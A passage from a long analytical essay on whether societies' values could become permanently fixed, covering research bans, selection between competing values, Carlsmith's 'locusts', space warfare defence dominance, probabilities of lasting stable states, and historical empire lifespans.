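It would be hard to ban philosophy and leave science alone. If a biologist discovers that an animal feels pain, a society with a rule against cruelty has a new moral question to answer. The ban would also need a censor, and a censor that understands a dangerous new argument well enough to recognise it might come to accept it. Using a simpler program as the censor would reduce that risk, but people could get around it more easily.

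A ban on new technology may also limit how long an institution can last. The ageing Sun is expected to make Earth unlivable for complex life within one to two billion years. Machines could last longer, but the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion years. An institution that stopped inventing before it could leave Earth might therefore last for millions of years, but not for trillions. It could learn to travel between the stars before banning invention, but until then it would risk the drift that the ban was meant to prevent.

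Today's AI agents show a similar tradeoff on a small scale. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose some of their earlier abilities as they keep adapting to new tasks, and that restricting how they change helps preserve those abilities. But too much restriction would stop them from learning anything new, and researchers don't yet know how to preserve old abilities without limiting new learning. The experiments concern skills, not values, and the restrictions were deliberately simple.

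A ban on research makes an institution's values last longer only if research is more likely to change them than the ban is to leave the institution fatally unprepared for a new threat. Suppose that allowing research carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of changing the values permanently. They would then have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A complete ban removes that risk, but it may leave the institution unable to deal with some new threat. If such a threat has a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying the institution each year, the values' chance of lasting a million years rises to 90%. If the annual risk of destruction is one in 500,000, their chance falls to 14%. The founders would have to estimate these risks before imposing the ban, because afterwards nobody could do the research needed to check their estimates.

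## Would competition keep the society moving?

An institution that preserves its founders' values perfectly can still lose ground to a rival whose values help it grow. If many independent powers coexist, the values most people hold after a million years will depend heavily on which powers have spread.

This is selection, the process behind biological evolution. It can work on values whenever groups hold different values, pass them on, and grow, copy themselves or conquer at different rates because of them, even if nobody changes their mind. The Hutterites, for example, grow faster than their neighbours just by having larger families.

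Even tiny differences in growth rate are enough to change a society if they last. Suppose two groups start out the same size, and one group's values make it grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster. After t years it is e^(0.001t) times as large as the other. The ratio is only 1.1 after a century, which could be mistaken for chance, but it is 2.7 after a thousand years and about 22,000 after 10,000 years. The total population doesn't have to grow for this to happen, because the faster-growing group can take over the other's share. With the same advantage, a group that began as one person in a million would make up half the population after about 13,800 years.

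Over long periods, steady selection also moves aims further than drift does. In the earlier drift model with no pull back (a = 1), aims typically end up 100 units from where they began after 10,000 steps. If selection also shifts the prevailing aims by 0.1 units in one direction at every step, selection alone moves them 1,000 units in that time. Over the first 100 steps, drift and selection would each contribute about 10 units, so an observer could easily miss the selection.

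These examples assume that the same values stay advantageous for thousands of years, but in recent history they haven't. Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI explains why in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Technology has changed so quickly that institutions suited to one stage haven't had time to displace the others before the next stage begins. Technological maturity would remove this source of upheaval, but it would also give the most competitive values enough time to displace the rest.

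### Rock, paper, scissors and dynamite

Competition might eventually end change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson describes how values could become fixed even without control by an immortal power. In a stable environment, competition between many independent parties could make the fittest values the most common, without anybody planning it. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central authority, so he worries that a body strong enough to enforce MacAskill's proposed limits on competition between values might impose its own.

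But competition doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a society contains three types of group, called rock, paper and scissors. Each type gains when it meets the type it beats, and loses equally when it meets the type that beats it. If r, p and s are their shares of the population, they grow at these rates:

rock: k(s − p)

paper: k(r − s)

scissors: k(p − r)

If the shares start at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, paper grows first because it has plenty of rock to beat and few scissors to lose to. As paper spreads, scissors begin to grow, and then rock recovers. The product of the three shares never changes in this model, so no type can die out, and each share swings between about 18% and 52% forever. If k is 0.001 a year, a full round takes roughly 11,000 years.

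If a fourth type, dynamite, beats the other three by the same margin and starts as one group in a million, it makes up half the society after about 13,800 years. After about another 13,800 years, all but one group in a million are dynamite, and the society has practically stopped changing.

In the original game, a move's success depends on what the others are playing, so scissors does better when paper becomes common. But dynamite does best whatever the others play, so no other move gains when it becomes common.

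Even the original game can stop cycling. If a loss hurts more than a win helps, the swings grow wider until one type becomes so rare that an accident could eliminate it. If scissors disappear, nothing beats paper, and paper takes over. If a win helps more than a loss hurts, the swings shrink and the society settles at a third of each type. In this simple model, the cycle continues forever only if a win helps exactly as much as a loss hurts.

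It also produces nothing new, since the same three types keep returning. Competition generates lasting novelty only if new types that can beat the current winners keep appearing, as the "rebels" did in Channon's simulation. A society that had run out of inventions would have lost its main source of new competitive advantages, though it might still find new ways to persuade or deceive its rivals.

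Loops like this are at least plausible in real contests. In a 2025 talk called "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. He gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

### Futures that nobody chose

People may dislike the outcome of competition, whether it is a cycle or a single winner. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone a little disappointed doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. An evolutionary future doesn't have to be bad, but it must differ greatly and persistently from what the most powerful parties would have chosen beforehand.

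Assadi's main historical example is farming. It produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than the people they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

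Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reports a more general claim from a speaker at this workshop on society after advanced AI. The speaker argued that institutions affect both how well people live and how well their society competes, so a harmless-looking technology can lower wellbeing if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit wellbeing. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The history of farming suggests that the mechanism is real, though it doesn't show how often it operates.

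Assadi sees two ways for an evolutionary future to become permanent. A set of practices might stay advantageous indefinitely once technology stagnates, as dynamite does in the model. Or competition might change people's values, so that even if they later gain control of their future, they choose it according to the changed values. Digital minds could change especially quickly, because people could copy and modify whichever ones did their jobs best. Assadi borrows an extreme case from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

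He thinks preventing this would require a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but that nearly everyone would rather avoid. Such a government might arise by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But the government would have to last. If it broke up after a million years and Earth stayed habitable for a billion, competition could shape society for the other 99.9% of that time.

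Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. States find coordination harder, partly because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide a disputed territory accordingly. The stronger country may then use its gains to demand more.

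Robots that enforce treaties might solve this problem, but each side would have to trust the other's engineers. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide a flaw in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country pretend to disarm. MacAskill is more hopeful in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, where he thinks two countries could make binding treaties if each could verify the goals of the other's military and police AI systems. That would require much better methods for understanding how those systems work internally.

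A group with a strong enough defensive advantage can ignore its competitors. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who kept their hunter-gatherer way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

From these conditions, he derives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

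The bound is 12.5% if each factor is 50%, and 0.8% if each is 20%. It is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi wants to show that people who dismiss an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. He doesn't argue for particular numbers.

### Can every agent use the same strategy?

The formula also assumes that without those conditions, competition will determine what the future is like. One reason to doubt this is that a superhuman agent could switch strategies whenever the situation changed, whereas rock can't turn into paper when scissors become rare. If all agents can switch strategies like this regardless of what they ultimately want, their values may not affect who wins.

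Carlsmith explains this by separating labour from the values that direct it. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, but the purpose comes from your concern for the children. He says humans will almost certainly be unable to compete with AI systems as workers, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems acted on them.

A utilitarian who wants to create as much happiness as possible could compete with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips by copying whatever the machine does, since both need energy, factories and defences. They differ only in how they eventually use what they gain. Carlsmith calls this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption", a name he takes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

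If the assumption holds, competition no longer selects between values. A utilitarian with 60% of the resources and a paperclip maker with 40% would tend to keep those shares, apart from luck, even if both replaced all their weapons every year. The society could be in constant turmoil while the balance between its values stayed the same.

However, agents would have to put off most of what they want. Suppose a society spends enough on concerts to grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than a rival that holds none. After 10,000 years, the rival is 22,000 times as large. The society can avoid this by investing now and holding the concerts later, but if the competition never ends, waiting a little longer will always give it an advantage. If it waits forever, it never holds the concerts and behaves just like a society that only wants to grow.

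If the utilitarian and the paperclip maker are both wasting resources on an arms race or a rush to colonise space, each would prefer that both slow down, so they have a reason to make a deal. They might even agree to hold the concerts. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such deals because everyone involved wants them to succeed, and better technology may help the parties make reliable promises.

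### Carlsmith's locusts

Some agents wouldn't want a deal. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which value growing and using up resources for their own sake. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would hate to waste so much metal, but the locusts wouldn't mind, and nobody could offer them anything they'd like better.

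Even a 1% speed advantage could matter if the first to arrive at a place keeps it. Suppose a careful civilisation sets out at 90% of the speed of light, and locusts leave from the same star 1,000 years later at 90.9%. The locusts overtake it after about 91,000 light-years, less than the width of the Milky Way, and reach everything further out first. The careful civilisation could match their speed only by burning resources it wanted to keep.

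Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith lists more ordinary ways values can affect success. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may need to protect fragile human bodies. It may pause to consider whether its plans are right while its rivals act. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

An agent might also gain by guarding less against value drift. The error correction and tests that keep an institution's values fixed take resources. If they reduce its annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, less careful rivals will outgrow it by the same factor of 22,000, and those rivals' values would keep changing. Competition could then keep values moving by putting institutions with fixed values at a disadvantage, at least where drift harmed an institution less than the safeguards did.

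At the talk, one questioner asked why society couldn't ban locusts and let everyone else live as they liked. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if locusts were the only threat, but said one would still have to work through the other cases. Another questioner pointed out that many of the disadvantages can also apply to agents with bad values, who can have scruples and vulnerabilities of their own. Carlsmith conceded that he was "a little cheat-sy" in picking whichever competitor good values would lose to. He took this as a reason for hope, because the real process that produces competitors may never produce that one.

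That is a good reply to the fear that some locust must exist, but it is less reassuring about gradual change, in which agents who want growth slightly more than their neighbours gain a small advantage in each generation. Carlsmith thinks such a pressure exists, as agents begin to value power and wealth for their own sake.

A third questioner thought competition might reward goodness, because firms in a market succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to demand in proportion to wealth. A market full of unconscious paperclip and staple makers could work well and still produce nothing of value to anyone else.

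He doesn't claim to know what a world of locusts would be like. They might converge on one optimised way of life, without consciousness or joy. But they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they might keep adapting to one another like species in an ecosystem. In that case the society would never settle, even if no one found it worth living in.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locusts. This frightens him because the controls could themselves lead to tyranny or stagnation. A commenter on the talk's transcript thinks he overestimates the danger from locusts. The commenter puts the chance that defence mostly dominates in space at around 80%, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. But the same commenter mentions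 a risk that ordinary defences would not stop. If it is possible to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space, an agent with few resources might destroy everything.

### War between galaxies

If defence dominates in space, the first division of territory could last almost indefinitely. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill considers several ways to divide the stars. Under "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful when settlement began would get the most. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. He thinks the division could come soon after advanced AI, because sending small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

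In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) makes the most detailed recent case that defenders would usually have the advantage. He says he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about details. He imagines a war between mature civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each civilisation can use most of its galaxy's energy, and neither can travel faster than light.

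The attacker has three main weapons. Lasers give no warning, because the first light to reach the victim is the attack itself. But the attacker aims using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, because stars move predictably. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that made a video about Millidge's essay, compares hitting a small habitat that keeps changing course to finding a needle in a galaxy-sized haystack.

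Very fast projectiles can carry sensors and steer towards their targets, but light from their launch arrives first. This table gives the longest possible warning, assuming the defender sees the launch.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour (within a solar system) | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 4 light-years (between neighbouring stars) | 5 months | 15 days |
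| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Defenders wouldn't have to destroy a projectile, since pushing it slightly off course would make it miss.

An invasion fleet has the hardest job because it has to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that the ships may find nothing at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking. The attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, braking from half the speed of light uses about 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives.

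Millidge concludes that an attacker would spend far more resources than the defender, and probably more than it could gain by settling the ruins. He allows two exceptions. An attacker might hate the other civilisation enough to attack anyway, or it might strike a young civilisation that hasn't yet built its defences.

An anonymous critic, in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, thinks the conclusion is probably right but disputes much of the physics. The critic's main objection is that laser beams spread out so much that hitting a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda would require a laser array at least 10¹⁴ metres across. But the critic's own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is about two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun, which seems possible for a civilisation that has already surrounded its stars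 with machinery. In any case, weaker lasers would hurt the attacker more than the defender, since the attacker has to fire across a much greater distance.

The critic also says that deflecting a projectile is hard. To move a million-tonne projectile sideways by 100 kilometres in its last 4,000 seconds, defenders must push it to 25 metres a second in that direction. With a thousand years' notice, a few thousandths of a millimetre a second would be enough. The projectile could steer back, so the outcome would depend on how much fuel it carried and how long the defenders could keep pushing. The critic's point about invasion fleets is stronger. A ship might brake with a magnetic sail, which needs no fuel, but it would still give off light as it slowed.

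The most important objection concerns Millidge's assumption that the two sides are equally strong. This assumption limits what the argument shows, because a civilisation that had settled a thousand galaxies might be willing to use a lot of resources to take one more, and it could overwhelm a neighbour even if attacking took a hundred times the resources of defending. The critic goes too far in calling the argument circular, however, because attack could also be easier than defence between two equally strong sides.

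Millidge's case is also weaker over shorter distances. MacAskill's division of territory concerns single stars, and an attack from a star's nearest neighbours could come with only weeks or months of warning. *Colder Wars*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, takes the opposite view from Millidge, arguing that mutual deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. It compares the situation to the early Cold War, when some people wanted the United States to attack Russia before it built up a nuclear arsenal.

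These views may describe different periods. A first strike is tempting if it can destroy the victim's ability to hit back, as it might for a civilisation living on one or two planets. It is much less tempting against billions of habitats scattered across a galaxy. If this is right, conflict would be most likely during the early years of settlement, and the winners would keep their territory once defence became easier than attack.

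### Frontiers and strangers

A defensive advantage would keep borders fixed, but the societies inside them could still change. A ruler would have to wait 2,000 years for an answer to any order sent to a colony 1,000 light-years away. The colonists might change their values in the meantime, and if their colony were easy to defend, the ruler couldn't force them to change back. Distance and strong defences would make a singleton harder to maintain and let the colonies diverge.

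Competition would also continue wherever there was empty space. Assadi describes a future in which colonists who use their resources only to reproduce and claim more territory gradually displace everyone else. If they moved 10 light-years at a time, crossing 100,000 light-years would take 10,000 moves. The people keenest to leave would go first each time, so the furthest stars would end up with those most devoted to travelling further. A society could avoid most of this by sending probes from home directly to each star, as MacAskill suggests, because there would be only one round of settlement.

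Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. No outside power could then threaten a group, although rivals within it could still fight.

Other civilisations could arrive long before that, in roughly a billion years by Hanson's estimate. Assadi leaves aliens out of his main argument but acknowledges, following Finnveden, that the same problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met. A world government that had ended competition among humans would have no authority over alien civilisations.

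A questioner suggested to Carlsmith that a civilisation that restrains its own competitiveness to protect what is good may lose to aliens that never did so. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully developed power-seekers, or at least fall into a wasteful arms race with them, but he suspects that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. MacAskill thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence doesn't dominate at 20%. Multiplying the two gives about a 10% chance of a serious contest with aliens. This is only an illustration, since neither estimate was made for this purpose and the two chances may be related.

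Even where defence is stronger than attack, it protects only those who have prepared. A society that wanted to be left alone for a billion years would have to keep its habitats moving, its sensors working and its weapons ready, even if it had never met an enemy.

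## Is a permanent state bound to arrive eventually?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to enter one given enough time. Over a billion years, even very unlikely things have time to happen.

Suppose a society has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of entering the stable state. Its chance of staying out for a million years is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%, so its chance of entering in that time is about 99.995%. The chance of entering reaches 50% after about 69,000 years. A smaller yearly chance only postpones the result. At 1 in 10 million, the chance of having entered reaches 99.995% after 100 million years.

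Postponement can matter, though, because extinction is also a permanent state and might come first. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters works out at about 1 in a million a year. If that rate held, a society with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of stabilising would have a 91% chance of doing so before it died out. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, that would fall to 9%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also explain why the yearly chance of a permanent state arriving is unlikely to be zero. Dictators may want lasting influence, libertarians may want permanent limits on interference with people's freedom, and almost everyone may want to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon that could end civilisation. A very rich society could pay for stability with a small share of its wealth. The three researchers think the bigger obstacle is getting different groups to agree on what to make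 stable.

### If the stable state has an exit

The calculation assumes that a society never leaves the stable state. Let p be the yearly chance of entering it, q the yearly chance of leaving it, and s the share of time that the society spends in it. Over a very long period, entries and exits must balance:

p(1 − s) = qs, so s = p/(p + q)

This table keeps p at 1 in 100,000 and varies how long the society stays each time.

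| Average stay | Long-run share of time in the state |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.3% |
| 10,000 years | 9% |
| 100,000 years | 50% |
| 1 million years | 91% |
| 1 billion years | 99.99% |

A "stable" state that lasts only as long as a typical empire hardly affects the long run, even though the society is certain to enter it many times, whereas a state that lasts a billion years is practically permanent.

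In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan puts a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for a thousand or more, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. He doesn't claim that the chance would stay the same after the first thousand years. If it did, and such governments lasted 2,000 years on average, humanity would repeatedly fall under totalitarian rule but be free of it about 91% of the time.

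### If the chance of entry shrinks

The other assumption is that p stays constant. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every century. The yearly chances then add up to about 0.144 over all future time, so the chance that the society never enters the stable state is e^(−0.144), or about 87%. If p stayed at 0.1%, the chance of staying out of that state for even 10,000 years would be only 0.005%.

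A society may still be certain to enter a permanent state even if its yearly chance of doing so keeps falling. If p is 1/(1,000 + t) after t years, it also starts at 0.1% and falls towards zero, but the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. The society has even odds of entering within 1,000 years and a 99.9% chance of entering within a million. It has any chance of staying out forever only if the sum of all its future yearly chances is finite. This is also what "fast enough" has to mean in Bostrom's argument that recurrent collapse must eventually end.

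Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that many stable states now seem possible, so if all of them became permanently very unlikely, society must already have stabilised to some extent. For example, it might have set up a lasting safeguard against dictators, or spread so widely across space that nobody could ever rule it all.

That is correct under their definition of lock-in, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. The conclusion is now that a society will eventually either fix some of its important features or become durably protected against having them fixed. People who fear a permanent tyranny would care a great deal which of these happened.

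### MacAskill's escape velocity

The chance of entering a permanent state might also be higher than it looks, because rulers wouldn't have to make their power permanent in one step. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The rulers could also extend their control in stages, securing their own positions first and fixing particular laws later.

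Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could increase its stability in stages. It could start before anyone had invented all the necessary technology, and before its leaders had decided which values to preserve, so there might never be a particular day when society became locked in.

Whether such rule would ever become permanent depends on the risk of failure in each period. Here are three illustrative regimes, all of which start with a 5% risk of losing power in the first 10 years:

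| How the regime develops | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years | Lasts a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period is 10 years, with a 5% risk | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Periods double in length, each with a 5% risk | 70% | 42% | 15% |
| Periods double in length, and the risk per period halves | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second regime has a 95% chance of surviving each period, but it will eventually fall because the periods never end. Only the third has a chance of lasting forever, because its risks add up to a finite total. MacAskill's "very likely" at each stage fits both the second and third regimes.

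The events that would lead to a permanent state might never begin. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

Rulers who got that far might still mistake their strength for security and stop adding protections. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state whose factions decide whether to accept the existing order or rebel at some loss to themselves. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can set off a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test the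 model against, and it would apply less to rulers who didn't need any faction's cooperation because machines did all the work.

If time in power usually helped rulers entrench themselves, their risk of losing it should fall the longer they ruled. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that this risk stayed constant for Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911, whose reigns had a half-life of 10 years. An emperor who had ruled for 20 years had the same even chance of ruling for 10 more as a new emperor.

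This may be weaker evidence against MacAskill than it first seems, because emperors also aged, which should have made them more likely to die each year. If the total risk stayed constant, the risk of overthrow may have been falling, and an emperor who didn't age might have become safer. *Cliophysics*, which studies African political systems, describes a different pattern in some countries. A new regime faces a high risk at first, then a lower, constant one as it wins over its opponents or they lose support. Later the risk rises again as the regime loses legitimacy. The early fall in risk resembles MacAskill's chain, and the later rise is one way the chain could break.

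MacAskill thinks the chain could start even before the technology for permanent rule exists. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for more than 250 years. If the country develops superintelligence first and builds AI systems that enforce a version of those values, the founders may have shaped the very long-run future. This is possible, but his example is one of history's most successful constitutions. Many other founders had similar hopes for constitutions that lasted only a few years.

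### How long empires have lasted

How long states last is a better guide than how long rulers reign, since a state can outlive everyone in it. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse didn't depend on its age, so one that had lasted 500 years was as likely to collapse in the following year as one that had lasted 50.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) checked this result with a list of 168 empires, about four times as many as Arbesman used. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. If the risk were constant, an average of 298 would imply a median of 207. It would also imply that about six of the empires lasted more than a thousand years, and five did. The fit is worse for the longest-lived empires. A constant risk implies about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the 168 would last 2,000 years, but Elam and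 the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted about that long. These durations depend on what counts as the same empire. For example, the list treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

Ciliberti attributes the constant risk to competition. An empire doesn't become safer as it ages, because its neighbours keep adapting too. He also found that most empires collapsed while still near their average size, and that those lasting less than 300 years typically showed no sign of shrinking first. Like Lawson and Oak's model, this suggests that a regime's apparent strength is a poor guide to how long it will last.

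*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), the study Hanson cites, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). In a passage quoted by Resilience, the researchers say the risk remained high after that, and contrast their result with the earlier finding that empires don't age. A state's risk of ending still rises much less with age than a person's risk of dying, which doubles about every six or seven years.

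The two results may be partly compatible. In Ciliberti's data, the average empire begins at about two-thirds of its maximum size, so the data may leave out many empires' safest years, when they were smaller states. Historians may also have missed many states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that distributes data on these states, warns that the dates are estimates and that not every ending was a collapse.

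None of these studies found that the typical state becomes safer with age. Size doesn't seem to help either. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities, includes nearly 700 large ones from the past 5,400 years. Those that arose after 500 BCE were much bigger but didn't last longer, and even most of the largest survived only a few centuries. None of them ruled the whole world, so the data can't show what would happen to a government without neighbours.

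At Ciliberti's average rate, an empire's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in a quadrillion. Its yearly risk of ending would have to be nearly 5,000 times lower for it to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

However, a way of life can outlast the state it existed under. Half of all Chinese reigns ended within 10 years, but China had emperors for more than 2,100 years. The survival data mostly record who lost power and when. The new rulers may have governed much as the old ones did, so some features of society could have been much more stable than these figures suggest.

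### Would an older civilisation be safer?

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, consider civilisations that do become safer with age. They are interested in how long signs of alien technology might last, and they use a standard formula for the hazard rate at age t:

h(t) = (k/T) × (t/T)^(k − 1)

T sets the timescale. If k is above 1, the risk rises with age, as it does for people. If k is 1, the risk stays constant. If k is below 1, the risk falls, as it often does for technologies and ideas. Most new ones soon disappear, but one that has lasted a long time will probably last much longer.

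In one of their illustrations, the risk rises for the first 1,000 years (k = 2), then stays at 1 in 10,000 a year until the civilisation is 10,000 years old, and falls after that (k = 0.2). Of the 10 million cases they simulated, half ended within about 800 years, but more than 100,000 lasted over a million years.

The first two stages look like the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found in real states, but on a longer timescale. The survival data offer no such support for the third stage, which produces the very long lives. Balbi and Ćirković suggest that a move from biological to artificial life might bring it about, but they say the model isn't meant as a realistic prediction. They are also modelling signs of technology, such as space probes, which may long outlast the society that built them.

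Even in this model nothing lasts forever, because the yearly risk falls too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite. By its formula, a civilisation that reaches 10,000 years has an 86% chance of reaching 20,000, but one that reaches a million years has only a 69% chance of reaching two million.

The average risk among surviving regimes can also fall over time even if each regime's own risk stays the same. Suppose half of all regimes have a 1% risk of falling each year and the other half have a 0.01% risk. The average is about 0.5% at first. After 1,000 years nearly all the fragile regimes have fallen, so the average among the survivors is close to 0.01%. A regime's long survival may be a sign that it was built well from the start, but this doesn't mean that a badly built regime would become secure by lasting longer.

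### After death, succession and foreign rivals

How much we can infer from this history about a society with advanced AI depends on why past regimes fell. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, when Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it.

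A dominant institution with loyal AI soldiers would have little to fear from rebellion. The three researchers don't claim the list is complete, but offer it to show that past instability is weak evidence against future stability.

A summary by Caplan, published by Econlib in 2005, shows how two of these causes can work together. He thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if it manages its successions well. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. But this contact can destroy the leaders' faith in the system. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession and about any movement towards world government. A world government run by rulers who didn't age would not face this dilemma at all.

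Removing only one cause may achieve little. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a recent study suggesting that 43 of 69 Roman rulers died violently, including by suicide or in battle, so a cure for ageing wouldn't have saved them.

If the causes act independently, their yearly risks add up, so a regime must remove nearly all of the risk to last very long. Suppose a regime has a total risk of 1 in 300 a year, split equally between the four causes. Removing three of them extends its average life from 300 years to only 1,200. Removing 99% of the total risk extends it to 30,000 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to remove 99.97% of the risk, including risks nobody had thought to list.

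But the causes may not be independent. Tim Kohler, who worked with Scheffer, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. If he is right, a regime could reduce many risks at once by keeping itself healthy. If it only removed triggers, it would stay fragile, and something else might eventually bring it down.

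Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states might become fragile because of environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Ending death, succession and foreign rivalry wouldn't automatically remove any of these. Inequality would be less dangerous to rulers who no longer needed human soldiers or workers, but complexity might be more dangerous, since a government that managed everything could become harder to repair, as Hanson fears.

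The researchers are cautious about applying their results to modern states. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that they stopped at 1800, partly because newer states often still exist and partly because states now behave in fundamentally different ways. Yet Scheffer also told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the forces that destabilised older ones. Both points are reasonable, but a medieval kingdom differs far less from a modern state than a modern state does from one run by AI systems that never die. We can therefore infer very little from the old survival rates about how long such a state would last.

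The University of Exeter also quotes a hopeful comment on the study, that some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve a particular set of values, because a state that reinvents itself may keep its name and borders but lose what its founders cared about most.

Past averages may also be a poor guide. Suppose regimes follow one another, and 999 in every 1,000 last 300 years and the remaining one lasts a million years. Society would spend about 77% of its time under the long-lived kind, but a historian who studied 324 regimes would have a 72% chance of finding none of that kind.

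## Can some things be fixed and the rest left open?

A society that feared both tyranny and blind competition might fix a few rules so that everything else could keep changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes at length, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to stop one set of values from taking over for good. If they fix nothing, he expects the ideologies that are best at winning wars and eliminating rivals to suppress the others.

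Most of the rules he suggests concern how values may spread. He wants to protect free speech, so that people change their minds through argument. He also suggests international limits on any one country's population, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes his idea of founding charter cities on Marxist, environmentalist or anarchist lines to find out which makes the best society. Quillette objects that a city isn't a laboratory, a fair complaint, especially if the residents can't leave.

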